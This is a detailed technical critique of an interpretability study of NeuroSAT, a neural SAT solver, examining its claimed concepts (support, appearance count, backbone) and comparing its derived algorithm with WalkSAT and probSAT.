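Only a support of 0 has its own range of distances. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the network distinguishes low support from high support but does not distinguish between high values. In runs that fail to find a solution, the distances match support less well.

A rough calculation shows that the number of times a variable occurs can't account for the PC1 figures Shoham and colleagues report, even though support tends to rise with that number. They don't test this directly by comparing variables that occur equally often but differ in support.

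In a planted formula, seven of the eight combinations of truth values satisfy a clause, and all seven are equally likely. In one of the seven, a given variable's literal is the only true one, so a variable that appears in d clauses has an average support of d/7. Support varies randomly around this average, so its correlation with d is only about √(1/7), or 0.38. A component that followed only d would therefore correlate modestly with support.

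If a variable's distance from zero depended only on d, it could not separate variables with no support from those with a support of 1 as well as it does in DENSE. At a density of 4.1, variables with no support occur in 10.5 clauses on average, and variables with a support of 1 in 11.5. The standard deviation in both groups is about 3.2, so they overlap almost completely. A cutoff between 13 and 14 occurrences would put 82 percent of the variables with no support below it, but only 26 percent of those with a support of 1 above it. Counting only the occurrences of the variable's true literal hardly improves these figures, to 84 and 28 percent. In DENSE, the cutoff on PC1 classifies 81 percent of the first group and at least 76 percent of the second correctly.

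This calculation treats NeuroSAT's solutions as if they were planted, which is only approximately true of random formulas. But the difference between 26 and 76 percent is too large for the approximation to matter much, so the distance from zero must reflect the current assignment as well as the formula.

It is less clear whether support is the exact quantity PC1 tracks. A clause with two true literals also gives some reason to keep each of them true, because it would become false if both changed. A score that also counted these clauses, at a lower weight, would closely follow support and could match PC1 as well or better. Shoham and colleagues don't compare support with such alternatives, so their results show that PC1 reflects how strongly the clauses hold a variable to its value, and support is one natural way to measure that.

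### Appearance count and the arch

The appearance count of a variable, the number of clauses that contain it, is a static concept. Shoham and colleagues find it in the plane of PC1 and PC2, where the literals form an arch and the variables with each count have their own fitted curve. They group the counts from 3 to 5 and those of 6 or more because the curves lie so close together. In successful runs, the following shares of variables are closest to a curve for their own count or group:

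| Appearance count | SPARSE | DENSE | PLANTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 77% | 49% | 86% |
| 3 to 5 | 85% | 65% | 88% |
| 6 or more | 85% | 76% | 96% |

They argue that even 50 percent is meaningful, since a small deviation can put a variable closest to the wrong curve. The number of variables behind each percentage also matters. At a density of 4.1, a variable occurs in 12.3 clauses on average, and about 98 percent of variables occur in six or more. Only about one in 12 formulas with 1,500 variables contains a variable that occurs exactly once. Low counts are even rarer in PLANTED, where Shoham and colleagues mark some of the results for their simplified networks as not available. The upper rows for DENSE and PLANTED therefore describe very few variables, and assigning every variable to the last group would be right almost every time. SPARSE is the best test because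 its variables have a wide range of low counts.

PCA often bends a single quantity into an arch across the first two components, which ecologists call the arch or horseshoe effect. Suppose five literals differ only in one quantity, with values from 0 to 4. Each embedding has four entries, which switch in turn from 0 to 1 as the quantity increases.

| Value | Embedding | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
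|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | −0.44 |

PC1 explains 65 percent of the variance and puts the literals in order. PC2 explains 18 percent, and its scores rise and then fall along that order, forming an arch. A literal's PC1 score determines its PC2 score, so PC2 adds no second quantity, even though the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, as PCA requires. The arch appears because each embedding entry responds to a different part of the range, so the embeddings follow a bent path through the four dimensions. PC1 captures the path's main direction and PC2 its bend.

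An LSTM computes its output with functions that level off at high and low values, so NeuroSAT's embeddings could easily follow such a path. Along PC1, the literals run from clearly False through undecided to clearly True. A literal and its negation have roughly opposite PC1 scores and similar PC2 scores, like the values 1 and 3 in the table. The arch disappears in planted formulas with a density of 15. Shoham and colleagues note that all the literals have high support there, which would leave the middle of the path empty. We would expect all this if a single quantity, running from strong support for False to strong support for True, produced both components.

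The gaps between the curves are better evidence than the arch that PC2 tracks appearance count. If PC2 depended only on PC1, variables with different counts would lie on the same curve. Shoham and colleagues show separate curves for variables that occur 2, 4 and 6 times in formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, although only about 40 variables in one such formula have these counts. A more general test would be to predict each literal's PC2 score from its PC1 score alone and then check whether appearance count explains the remaining differences. The percentages for SPARSE suggest that it would explain some of them.

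In every round, each literal sums one message from each clause that contains it, so the number of those clauses affects its embedding whether or not the solver uses that number. The embedding can therefore reflect the number without the network having learned to count.

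## NeuroSAT: whether the concepts matter for solving formulas

Shoham and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that their concepts matter for solving formulas. They compare successful runs with failed ones, look at variables that have only one possible value, remove most of the components' entries, and train simpler networks. They never change NeuroSAT's internal state during a run to see whether its answer changes, so each result could have other explanations.

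### Support in failed runs

When NeuroSAT fails on a dense formula, its PC1 scores match support less closely. Shoham and colleagues divide the failures into near failures, which end at a Hamming distance of about 1 percent from a satisfying assignment, and far failures, which end more than 10 percent away. The table gives the share of cases in which the PC1 distance falls within the range for the variable's support.

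| Support | Successful runs | Near failures | Far failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 60% or 46% | 46% or 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 76% | 61% |

A support of 0 has double values because the paper's main table and appendix disagree. The main table gives 60 percent for near failures and 46 percent for far ones, and the appendix reverses the two numbers. With the main table's order, the match gets worse at each step in every row, and Shoham and colleagues conclude that support is closely tied to how the network operates. With the appendix's order, this pattern holds only for supports of 1 to 3.

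Results for two simpler networks in the same appendix make its order plausible. In both, far failures match better than near failures for a support of 0, at 95 against 49 percent in one network and 57 against 46 percent in the other. The 95 percent doesn't show accuracy, because almost every variable in those runs probably lies near zero. Only 6 percent of their cases with a support of 1 fall in the range for that support, and 1 percent or fewer of those with a support of 2 or 3 fall in theirs. The assignment comes from the sign of PC1 and support depends on the assignment, so support can hardly be measured reliably in a run whose scores stay near zero.

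The drop from successful to failed runs doesn't depend on the discrepancy, but other differences between the runs could produce the drop. For instance, the failures involve harder formulas. DENSE has equal numbers of formulas at five densities, and NeuroSAT solves every formula at density 3.75, so none of the failures come from that density. Judging by its success rates, about a third of the successful runs do.

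A successful run also includes the rounds after NeuroSAT has found the solution. Selsam and colleagues describe a sudden change at that point. Until then only a few scattered literals vote for satisfiability, and afterwards all of them do, with high confidence. In runs without this change, the network keeps predicting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. Comparing successful and failed runs therefore partly compares a network that has found a solution with one that is still searching. It would be fairer to compare failed runs with the early rounds of successful ones.

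A change of scale could also lower the percentages, because Shoham and colleagues use the same ranges for all runs. For example, variables with a support of 1 should lie between 1.6 and 2.8. If every distance in a failed run were a third smaller, a variable at 2.2 would move to about 1.5 and count as a mismatch, even though the variables would still be in the same order.

Shoham and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that the appearance count is also harder to read in failed runs. That count depends only on the formula, so a wrong assignment can't change it. If its encoding also gets worse, failure probably disturbs the whole arrangement of the embeddings, including how they encode support.

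PC1 might also track a quantity that matches support only once the formula is solved. Suppose x is True and is the only true literal in three clauses, while two unsatisfied clauses contain ¬x. Changing x to False would satisfy those two clauses but leave the other three unsatisfied. A score that weighed both effects would be closer to zero than x's support of 3. A solved formula has no unsatisfied clauses, so the same score would follow support closely.

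This would explain far failures better than near ones. In a near failure with 1,500 variables, about 15 have the wrong value, and every unsatisfied clause must contain at least one of them. At a density of 4.1, that limits the unsatisfied clauses to about 185 out of 6,150, and the real number is probably much lower. Most variables would not occur in any unsatisfied clause.

Poor encoding of support could still cause failures. Shoham and colleagues point out that failed runs place some high-support variables where low-support ones belong, and that NeuroSAT then has difficulty setting them correctly. If NeuroSAT treats such a variable as uncertain, it might change the variable's value and make several clauses false. But wrong values elsewhere could just as well have moved the variable's score towards zero. To tell whether the poor encoding or the wrong values came first, we would need to measure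 how well the scores matched support early in the run, before the outcome was clear, and compare formulas of equal difficulty.

The cleanest way to test whether support is harder to read when the network fails would be to compare successful and failed runs on the same formula. NeuroSAT can't provide this comparison because it always starts from the same vectors, but Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, trained similar networks that start from random ones. Their networks can get stuck in local optima, and a new start sometimes leads to a different result. With five starts and 125 rounds instead of one start and 25 rounds, the share of correct decisions on formulas with 40 variables rose from 84 to 93 percent. Half of these formulas are satisfiable and the unsatisfiable ones always count as correct, so the share of satisfiable formulas solved rose from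 68 to 86 percent. Formulas that a network solves from some starts but not from others could be used for the comparison.

### Failure and the shape of the graph

*A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (Skenderi, 2026) attributes failure to the structure of the formula's graph. With each round, a literal's embedding should reflect a rapidly growing part of the graph, but its number of entries stays the same. The resulting loss of distant information is called oversquashing, and earlier theory ties it to edges with strongly negative curvature. An edge has negative curvature when few other connections link the neighbors of its two ends, so messages between the two neighborhoods have to pass through that edge.

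For an edge between a clause with k literals and a literal that occurs in d clauses, where both numbers are at least 2, the curvature is at least

2/d + 2/k − 2.

The curvature exceeds this value only if the edge is in a cycle of four edges, and such cycles are rare in large random formulas. With three literals per clause, the value is −0.33 for a literal that occurs twice and −1.05 for one that occurs seven times. Skenderi proves that the curvature approaches 2/k − 2 as the density grows, which is −1.33 for three literals per clause and −1.5 for four.

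In Skenderi's experiments on random formulas with 256 variables, NeuroSAT solves fewer formulas as the average curvature falls. But higher density both lowers the curvature and makes the formulas harder, so the correlation alone doesn't show that curvature causes the failures. The small change in curvature is also a problem for a causal explanation. For dense formulas with three literals per clause and density c, the expression above averages about −(4/3)(1 − 1/c). Between densities of 3.8 and 4.25, this average falls only from −0.98 to −1.02, while NeuroSAT's success rate in Shoham and colleagues' runs falls from 100 to 43 percent.

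Planted formulas with a density of 15 have an average curvature of about −1.24, yet NeuroSAT solves all of them, so strongly negative curvature alone does not make it fail. These formulas may need less information from far away, because the literals of the planted solution occur more often than their negations. At this density, the majority vote alone gets about 83 percent of the variables right.

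Skenderi also changed the graphs of test formulas to make their curvature less negative, without retraining the networks. NeuroSAT's success rate rose from 69 to 82 percent on formulas with three literals per clause and from 44 to 69 percent on those with four. However, the published procedure adds edges between clauses and literals, which adds literals to the clauses. A fourth literal halves the share of assignments that a clause rules out, from one eighth to one sixteenth. Skenderi acknowledges that the procedure changes the constraints. Running a classical solver on the same altered formulas would show how much of the improvement comes from the formulas being easier to solve.

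Across four datasets, a score that combines curvature and density has a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for density alone. The high correlation is due to one dataset, the formulas with four literals per clause, which has by far the highest score and error rate. Across the other three datasets the correlation is −0.92, so the results provide little evidence about curvature in general.

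If oversquashing causes some failures, poor encoding of support is more likely to be a consequence of those failures than their cause. A variable's support depends only on its own clauses and the other literals in them, which are at most two edges away. Oversquashing mainly affects information from farther away, which the network needs to coordinate the values of distant variables. It would therefore lead to wrong assignments first, and those would cause the mismatch with support.

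One of Skenderi's plots suggests that the embeddings can become easier to read without the network solving more formulas. When the network learned to weight messages by the curvature of their edges, a straight line could separate true literals from false ones in a two-dimensional plot for formulas with four literals per clause. The success rate was 43.6 percent both with and without the weighting. However, this plot concerns truth values rather than support.

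### Backbone variables

A backbone variable has the same value in every satisfying assignment. Shoham and colleagues treat the backbone as a more complex concept built on support, and report two experiments in which NeuroSAT appears to recognize it.

The two concepts are closely related, because a backbone variable must have a support of at least 1 in every satisfying assignment. If its support were 0 in one of them, every clause it makes true would contain another true literal, so changing the variable's value would leave all the clauses true. The result would be a satisfying assignment with a different value for the variable, which contradicts the definition of the backbone.

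A variable can have support in every satisfying assignment without belonging to the backbone. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) has two satisfying assignments, each with one variable True and the other False. Both variables have a support of 1 in each assignment, but neither belongs to the backbone because their values differ between the two. Support accounts only for changing one variable at a time, while backbone membership also depends on whether changing several variables together leads to another solution.

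In one experiment, Shoham and colleagues tested NeuroSAT on random 100-variable formulas from SATLIB, a library of SAT problems. They used 800 formulas from each of four groups, with backbones containing 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the variables, and found the backbones with an exact solver. Whenever NeuroSAT found a solution, every backbone variable had a PC1 score outside the interval from −2 to 2, which they regard as the range for a support of 0, and whenever it failed, at least one backbone variable had a score inside that interval.

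The result for solved formulas is what we would expect if PC1 tracks support, since no backbone variable can have a support of 0 in a satisfying assignment. The result for failures is weaker evidence. When NeuroSAT fails, it hasn't found a satisfying assignment, so a backbone variable can have a support of 0. Each formula also has at least 30 backbone variables, and a disorderly run could easily place one of them near zero.

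The lack of any exceptions in solved formulas is more surprising. In DENSE, variables with a support of 1 typically lie between 1.6 and 2.8, so some such backbone variables should fall just inside the interval. Perhaps backbone variables lie farther from zero than their support alone would predict, which would be evidence that NeuroSAT represents the backbone. The distances might also be larger in these smaller formulas. Comparing backbone variables with other variables of the same support would help decide between these explanations.

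In the other experiment, Shoham and colleagues made a planted formula with 1,000 variables and 15,000 clauses unsatisfiable by adding one clause. They picked three backbone variables, x, y and z, which we can take to be True in the planted solution, and added (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z). NeuroSAT moved the three variables to the part of the plot where variables with a support of 0 belong, along with literals from the clauses that the three support. Adding such a clause for three variables outside the backbone left the formula satisfiable, because some solution of the original formula makes x False, and the plot showed no such change.

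Shoham and colleagues looked at 100 plots of formulas with densities between 9 and 16 and consistently saw the same pattern, but they give no counts or distances, which would have been easy to measure. If the positions were random, the chance that three given variables out of 1,000 are the three closest to zero would be 1 in 166 million, so finding this in even a few formulas would show that the effect is real.

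Even so, NeuroSAT could produce this effect without representing the backbone. The added clause contains all three variables and is the only clause unsatisfied under the planted solution, so a network that detects unsatisfied clauses could single out the three variables from this alone. If the three variables were outside the backbone, the network could satisfy the clause by changing one of them and adjusting others if necessary, which would leave no unsatisfied clause to detect.

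The comparison also does not separate backbone membership from support. At a density of 15, variables have an average support of about 6 under the planted solution, and only one or two in 1,000 have none. Variables outside the backbone are therefore rare at such densities, and most of them probably have a support of 0. The two groups of three would differ greatly in support even if NeuroSAT did not represent backbones at all.

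The movement towards zero is hard to explain if PC1 measures only support, because adding the clause doesn't change how many clauses x, y and z support under the planted solution. Shoham and colleagues interpret the new positions as the support that the three variables should have to avoid a contradiction. The movement also fits a score that weighs a variable's support against the number of unsatisfied clauses that would become true if its value changed. For that score to explain the movement, one unsatisfied clause would have to count about as much as several supported ones.

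### Truncated components

Shoham and colleagues take their results with components truncated to 16 entries as evidence that the concepts are minimal. Truncation has little effect on the match with truth values and support in the clauses, but it weakens the match with the majority vote and the appearance count.

| Measure | Formulas | Full component | Truncated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory variables | DENSE | 3.2% | 4.0% |
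| Clauses with one true literal and a positive score | DENSE | 89% | 87% |
| Formulas solved | Random, density 4.25 | 43% | 43% |
| Distance from the majority vote after one round | DENSE | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| Variables closest to the curve for their count, count of 2 | SPARSE | 77% | 60% |
| The same, count of 6 or more | SPARSE | 85% | 71% |

The results for support in the variables are mixed. In DENSE, the share of matches for a support of 0 rises from 81 to 98 percent after truncation. But the ranges for 0 and 1 now overlap between 0.3 and 0.5 on the new scale, so a variable in the overlap counts as a match for either value. In SPARSE, the range for a support of 2 shrinks to 0.87 to 1.2, but the range for a support of 3 is still 3 to 3.7. The unchanged range is probably a copying error.

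The method that Shoham and colleagues describe truncates only the components, which are directions for reading the embeddings. NeuroSAT would still compute with all 128 embedding entries in every round, so the truncated version, which the appendix calls "Sparse NeuroSAT", would not be a smaller network.

The success rates fit this description. At densities from 4.0 to 4.25, the truncated and full components give exactly the same rates, even though their assignments after the first round differ. If truncation had changed the computation, we would expect at least small differences in how many formulas NeuroSAT solved. Identical rates make sense if both components are applied to the same runs and the two clusters of literals end up so far apart that either direction separates them.

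To test whether NeuroSAT could solve formulas with only those 16 entries, researchers would have to set the other embedding entries to zero after every round and let the network continue.

### Two simpler networks

Shoham and colleagues also simplified NeuroSAT. In one version, they replaced the LSTMs with plain recurrent units, which add linear functions of the incoming messages and the previous state, then apply a single tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. They trained this network on the same formulas and satisfiability labels as NeuroSAT.

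In a second version, which they call DetangledNeuroSAT, they also removed the clauses' memory of earlier rounds. One round becomes

C(t+1) = tanh( FC(Aᵀ·L(t)) )

L(t+1) = tanh( FC(A·C(t)) + FC(L(t) − Flip(L(t))) ),

where each FC is a linear layer with its own weights. This network has 91 percent fewer parameters than NeuroSAT. It failed to learn from satisfiability labels, so Shoham and colleagues trained it as a student to imitate NeuroSAT's internal states.

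They state that both networks solve formulas at the same rates as NeuroSAT. That is roughly true of planted formulas, where all three networks solve at least 96 percent at every density listed. On dense random formulas, their own appendix gives different rates:

| Density | NeuroSAT | Recurrent network | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
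| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

DENSE contains 400 formulas at each density from 4.0 up. If each rate was measured on all 400, chance would usually shift it by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so the differences at 4.25 are real. But then the recurrent network's jump from 32 to 63 percent between densities of 4.1 and 4.2 is very strange, because formulas should get harder as density rises. Some of the rates may come from smaller or uneven samples. Either way, the student's rate is below NeuroSAT's in every row.

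The student nevertheless matches the concepts about as well as NeuroSAT does. In DENSE, both networks have 3.2 percent contradictory variables and give a positive score to 89 percent of the clauses with exactly one true literal. In successful runs, 80 to 88 percent of the student's cases fall in the range for their support, compared with 76 to 92 percent for NeuroSAT. Each network has its own ranges, so these last figures are only roughly comparable. A network can therefore do well on these measures and still solve far fewer formulas. Either NeuroSAT also relies on something else, or it uses the concepts in a way that the measures don't capture.

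Some of the student's agreement also comes from its design. Subtracting Flip(L) from L gives exactly opposite results for a literal and its negation, which makes opposite truth values easier to represent. The clause messages can still move both in the same direction, so the design doesn't guarantee a consistent assignment.

The recurrent network learned without a teacher, from the same labels as NeuroSAT, so it gives better evidence that the concepts arise from training on this task. But the network may not be easy to reproduce. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks on satisfiability labels, using a graph with separate nodes for a variable and its negation, as in NeuroSAT. Their networks performed close to chance. They found the training very sensitive to its settings. Their networks also differed from Shoham and colleagues' in using random starting vectors and scaling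 embeddings to length 1, among other things.

### What the student learned

To train the student, Shoham and colleagues attached linear encoders to both the student and NeuroSAT, with separate encoders for literals and clauses. Each encoder compresses a 128-entry embedding to 64 numbers. Training reduced the squared difference between the two networks' compressed states over 50 rounds, alternating between the literals and the clauses.

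The student used 64 numbers, although two components hold 98 percent of the variance. Shoham and colleagues report that training on all 128 entries did not converge, but they don't report trying fewer than 64. They seem to have chosen 64 by counting the entries in the truncated components. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that two numbers would be too few.

There are still good reasons to expect that two would not be enough:

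- The 98 percent mostly reflects later rounds, whereas the student learned from the first 50.
- The components describe only the embeddings L and C. Information in NeuroSAT's LSTM vectors may appear in the embeddings only later, and the student has no such vectors.
- A direction with little variance can have a large effect. If its scores vary a tenth as much as those on PC1, it has only a hundredth of the variance, but a weight ten times as large gives it the same influence on the next round.

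Small errors could also add up, because each round starts from the result of the one before.

Mojžíšek and colleagues trained networks with embeddings of different sizes. Accuracy was 78 percent with 16 dimensions, 85 percent with 32 and 87 percent with 64, then changed little, reaching 88 percent with 256. Their architecture differs from NeuroSAT's, and small networks can be harder to train even when they could represent a solution. But the results suggest that a solver benefits from many more than two dimensions, and that 64 are about as good as 128.

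Shoham and colleagues regard the student as evidence that the concepts are teachable, which is part of their definition of a concept. However, the training never refers to support, the majority vote or any other named concept. The student learns to reproduce whatever the 64 numbers contain, and we can't tell which part helped. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, taught chess concepts to grandmasters using positions chosen to illustrate one concept at a time.

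The student may have needed more detailed feedback than a single label per formula. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that the kind of recurrent network that failed with satisfiability labels solved 49 percent of the satisfiable formulas with 40 variables when trained on satisfying assignments, and 51 percent when trained to reduce a penalty for unsatisfied clauses. Neither method used a teacher network or specified any of the concepts.

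Shoham and colleagues would have preferred to match the leading components, but they explain that PCA is not differentiable, which training requires. This is a problem only if the components must be recomputed as the student changes. They could have computed NeuroSAT's PC1 and PC2 once and trained the student to match the scores on those two fixed directions, because projecting onto a fixed direction is linear and therefore differentiable. If that student solved as many formulas as one trained on all 64 numbers, it would be much stronger evidence that the two components contain what a solver needs. Training another student to match only the current assignment and each variable's support would test the named concepts directly.

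## NeuroSAT: the algorithm written from its concepts, and a rival account

If the concepts explain how NeuroSAT solves formulas, it should be possible to write its algorithm in terms of them. Shoham and colleagues did this in a few lines of pseudocode, which they describe as a variant of WalkSAT, a classical search algorithm. Another group studied similar networks and instead described the network as gradually moving points through a continuous space, with truth values emerging only at the end.

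### WalkSAT and the break count

Local search keeps a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time, from True to False or back, until every clause is true. Seitz, Alava and Orponen (2005), in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, describe WalkSAT in these steps:

1. Start from a random assignment.
2. If it satisfies the formula, stop.
3. Pick an unsatisfied clause at random.
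4. If flipping some variable in the clause would leave all the true clauses true, flip one such variable at random.
5. Otherwise, flip a random variable in the clause with probability p. With probability 1 − p, flip the variable that makes the fewest true clauses false.
6. Return to step 2.

Take the formula G from the discussion of the majority vote:

G = (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄)

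If x₁ and x₂ are False and x₃ and x₄ are True, only the second clause is unsatisfied. Balint and Schöning (2012), in *Choosing Probability Distributions for Stochastic Local Search*, describe a flip with two numbers. The make count is the number of unsatisfied clauses that become satisfied, and the break count is the number of satisfied clauses that become unsatisfied.

| Variable | Make count | Break count |
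|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 |

WalkSAT picks the second clause, which contains x₁, x₃ and x₄. Flipping x₁ or x₄ would make no other clause false, so WalkSAT flips one of them and reaches a solution. Flipping x₃ would have made the third clause false.

A variable's break count equals its support, because flipping the variable breaks exactly the clauses in which its literal is the only true one. Local search therefore used support, the central concept of Shoham and colleagues' study, long before NeuroSAT.

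Break counts also matter a great deal to local search. An algorithm that ignores them and always flips a random variable from the chosen clause solves random formulas in time proportional to their size only up to a density of about 2.7. Seitz and colleagues found that WalkSAT with p near 0.57 still runs in time proportional to formula size at densities slightly above 4.2, close to the threshold where solutions disappear.

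### NeuroSAT in pseudocode

Shoham and colleagues summarize a 500-round run of NeuroSAT as follows:

1. In round 1, set every variable by majority vote.
2. In rounds 1 to 30, compute the support of all variables.
3. In each round from 31 to 500, draw a variable at random, with a probability that falls as support rises, and flip it.
4. Return the assignment after round 500.

They took the probabilities in step 3 from 100 runs on formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, counting how often variables with a support of 0, 1 or 2 changed in each round. Variables with less support changed more often, and the same pattern held at the other densities in DENSE.

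They present the pseudocode only as the guiding principles of what NeuroSAT does, not as an exact copy. They also make no claim about what guides the network in the first 30 rounds, when it flips tens of variables per round and moves closer to a solution.

NeuroSAT probably does much of its work in those rounds. By a rough calculation, the majority vote leaves about 360 of the 6,150 clauses in such a formula unsatisfied, and a random assignment leaves about 770. If NeuroSAT flips 20 variables per round, it makes 600 flips by round 30. Step 2 of the pseudocode only computes support, so the pseudocode makes no flips in that time and its loop has to start from the majority vote.

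The loop then makes 470 flips, about one for every three variables. Balint and Schöning's solver, which they tuned for this kind of problem, needed about 2,000 flips per variable on very large formulas with a density of 4.2. Formulas with a density of 4.1 are easier, but the difference in flips is so large that the pseudocode would probably solve few of them.

The loop also lacks two parts of WalkSAT. It doesn't restrict its choice to variables in unsatisfied clauses, although Seitz and colleagues cite early tests in which WalkSAT beat a similar algorithm without this restriction by several orders of magnitude. In a solution at density 4.1, roughly 260 of the 1,500 variables should have a support of 0. Near the end of a search, most of these are in no unsatisfied clause, so flipping one neither satisfies nor breaks a clause. The second missing part is a stopping rule. The loop keeps running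 after it reaches a solution, and if it later flips a variable with support, it breaks the solution.

Shoham and colleagues report no run of the pseudocode, so there is no success rate to compare with NeuroSAT's 48 percent at density 4.1. A useful test would add the missing parts and start the loop once from the majority vote and once from NeuroSAT's assignment after round 30. If the loop matched NeuroSAT only when started from the round 30 assignment, it would describe how the network finishes a solution but not how it finds most of one. Since NeuroSAT uses no randomness, the test could also check whether the loop tends to flip the same variables as NeuroSAT.

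The flip probabilities may also have a simpler explanation. Shoham and colleagues report that NeuroSAT changes only literals with a PC1 score between −2 and 2. A variable's score has to cross zero for the variable to flip. If scores move in small steps, only variables already near zero can flip, and most of those have little support. The pattern would then follow from how the embeddings encode support, even if the network had no rule for choosing which variable to flip.

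### SupportSAT-01

Shoham and colleagues based a new version of WalkSAT, SupportSAT-01, on the flip probabilities. With probability 2/3, it flips a randomly chosen variable that has a support of 0 and occurs in an unsatisfied clause. With probability 1/3, it flips a variable with a support of 1.

SupportSAT-01 converged fastest on 40 formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, followed by a version of WalkSAT called WalkSAT++ and then by WalkSAT itself. All three started from the majority vote. The reported improvement over WalkSAT was about 1.5 times.

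WalkSAT++ flips a variable with a support of 0 whenever it can, and otherwise makes a WalkSAT move. Shoham and colleagues credit this version to Seitz and colleagues, but in the latter's paper it is just WalkSAT, because step 4 above already includes the rule. The slowest algorithm in the comparison therefore seems to lack a standard step, and Shoham and colleagues don't report the speedup over WalkSAT++, which has it.

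They set p to 0.1 after trying values in steps of 0.1. Seitz and colleagues found that for formulas with 100,000 variables, even p = 0.45 is too low beyond a density of about 4.1. The best value could be lower for smaller formulas. It could also be lower without step 4, because the algorithm can then make a random move even when a flip that breaks nothing is available. A low p also speeds up early progress but makes it harder to escape dead ends later, so the best value depends on whether the goal is to get close to a solution or to find one.

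SupportSAT-01 changes which variables can be flipped as well as the probabilities. WalkSAT can flip only a variable in the clause it has picked, whereas SupportSAT-01 can search all the unsatisfied clauses for a variable with no support. *A novel local search based on variable-focusing for random K-SAT* (2013) had already introduced a search that picks among the variables of all unsatisfied clauses. The comparison doesn't show whether the speedup comes from this wider choice or from the 2-to-1 split inspired by NeuroSAT.

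The rule also doesn't specify what happens when no unsatisfied clause contains a variable with support 0, or whether a variable with support 1 has to occur in an unsatisfied clause. It never flips a variable with support 2 or more, which could trap the search if every nearby solution requires such a flip.

NeuroSAT itself converged faster than all three algorithms. But one of its rounds updates every literal and clause, while one step of local search flips a single variable, which affects only about 12 clauses on average at a density of 4.1. So a comparison of running times could turn out very differently.

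### Flipping by break count before NeuroSAT

Balint and Schöning had already built a solver, probSAT, around the same principle. It picks an unsatisfied clause at random and flips one of its variables, chosen with a probability that depends on the variable's break count b. They tried weights that fall exponentially, such as 2.5^(−b), and polynomially, such as (1 + b)^(−2.3). Each variable's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the clause.

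If a clause contains variables with break counts of 0, 1 and 2, the rules choose as follows:

| Algorithm | Break count 0 | Break count 1 | Break count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| probSAT, exponential | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| probSAT, polynomial | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| SupportSAT-01 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The last row assumes that these three variables are the only candidates. SupportSAT-01 then comes close to the exponential version of probSAT, except that it never accepts a break count of 2. Like probSAT, it sometimes breaks a clause even when another choice would break none.

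Seitz and colleagues used a related rule in 2005. Their Focused Metropolis Search accepts every flip that doesn't increase the number of unsatisfied clauses. It accepts an increase of one with probability about 0.36 and an increase of two with the square of that, about 0.13.

The polynomial version of probSAT outperformed WalkSAT with p = 0.567. On formulas with 10,000 variables and a density of 4.2, it averaged 23 seconds and WalkSAT averaged 62. On large formulas from a 2011 competition, the averages were 54 and 172 seconds. These averages count a run that exceeds the time limit as ten times the limit. Balint and Schöning obtained a larger speedup than the one claimed for SupportSAT-01, against a better-tuned baseline and on harder formulas.

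NeuroSAT may well have given Shoham and colleagues the idea for SupportSAT-01, but the algorithm's main principle was already 12 years old. To show that the network had led to a better algorithm, they would have needed to compare SupportSAT-01 with probSAT. The resemblance does support the claim that NeuroSAT's embeddings contain a quantity useful for solving formulas, since people had independently found that a good solver can rely on it.

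Balint and Schöning's experiments also bear on whether PC1 tracks support alone or weighs it against unsatisfied clauses. Older solvers usually scored a flip by its make count minus its break count. In probSAT, ignoring the make count worked almost as well as the best setting, which slightly penalized higher make counts. So a solver doesn't need to encode both numbers in one score. But probSAT considers only variables in an unsatisfied clause, so every candidate has a make count of at least 1. A network that updates every variable at once has no such filter and may need the make count more.

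### Replacing truth values with vectors

*Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) compares the network to an algorithm for MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The algorithm replaces the truth values with vectors that it can move gradually, and it produces a definite assignment only at the end.

Consider three clauses that can't all be true: x₁ ∨ x₂, ¬x₁ and ¬x₂. Give each variable a number y₁ or y₂ that is either 1 or −1, and add a reference number y₀ that stands for True. A variable is True if its number equals y₀. The clauses then have the values

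(3 + y₀y₁ + y₀y₂ − y₁y₂)/4, (1 − y₀y₁)/2 and (1 − y₀y₂)/2.

Each expression is 1 when its clause is true and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 7/4 − (y₀y₁ + y₀y₂ + y₁y₂)/4, and the best assignments give 2.

The relaxation allows y₀, y₁ and y₂ to be vectors of length 1 and replaces each product with an inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The sum is now largest when the three vectors point 120 degrees apart. Each inner product is then −1/2, and the sum is 17/8, or 2.125. This is more than any assignment can achieve but less than 3, which proves that no assignment satisfies all three clauses.

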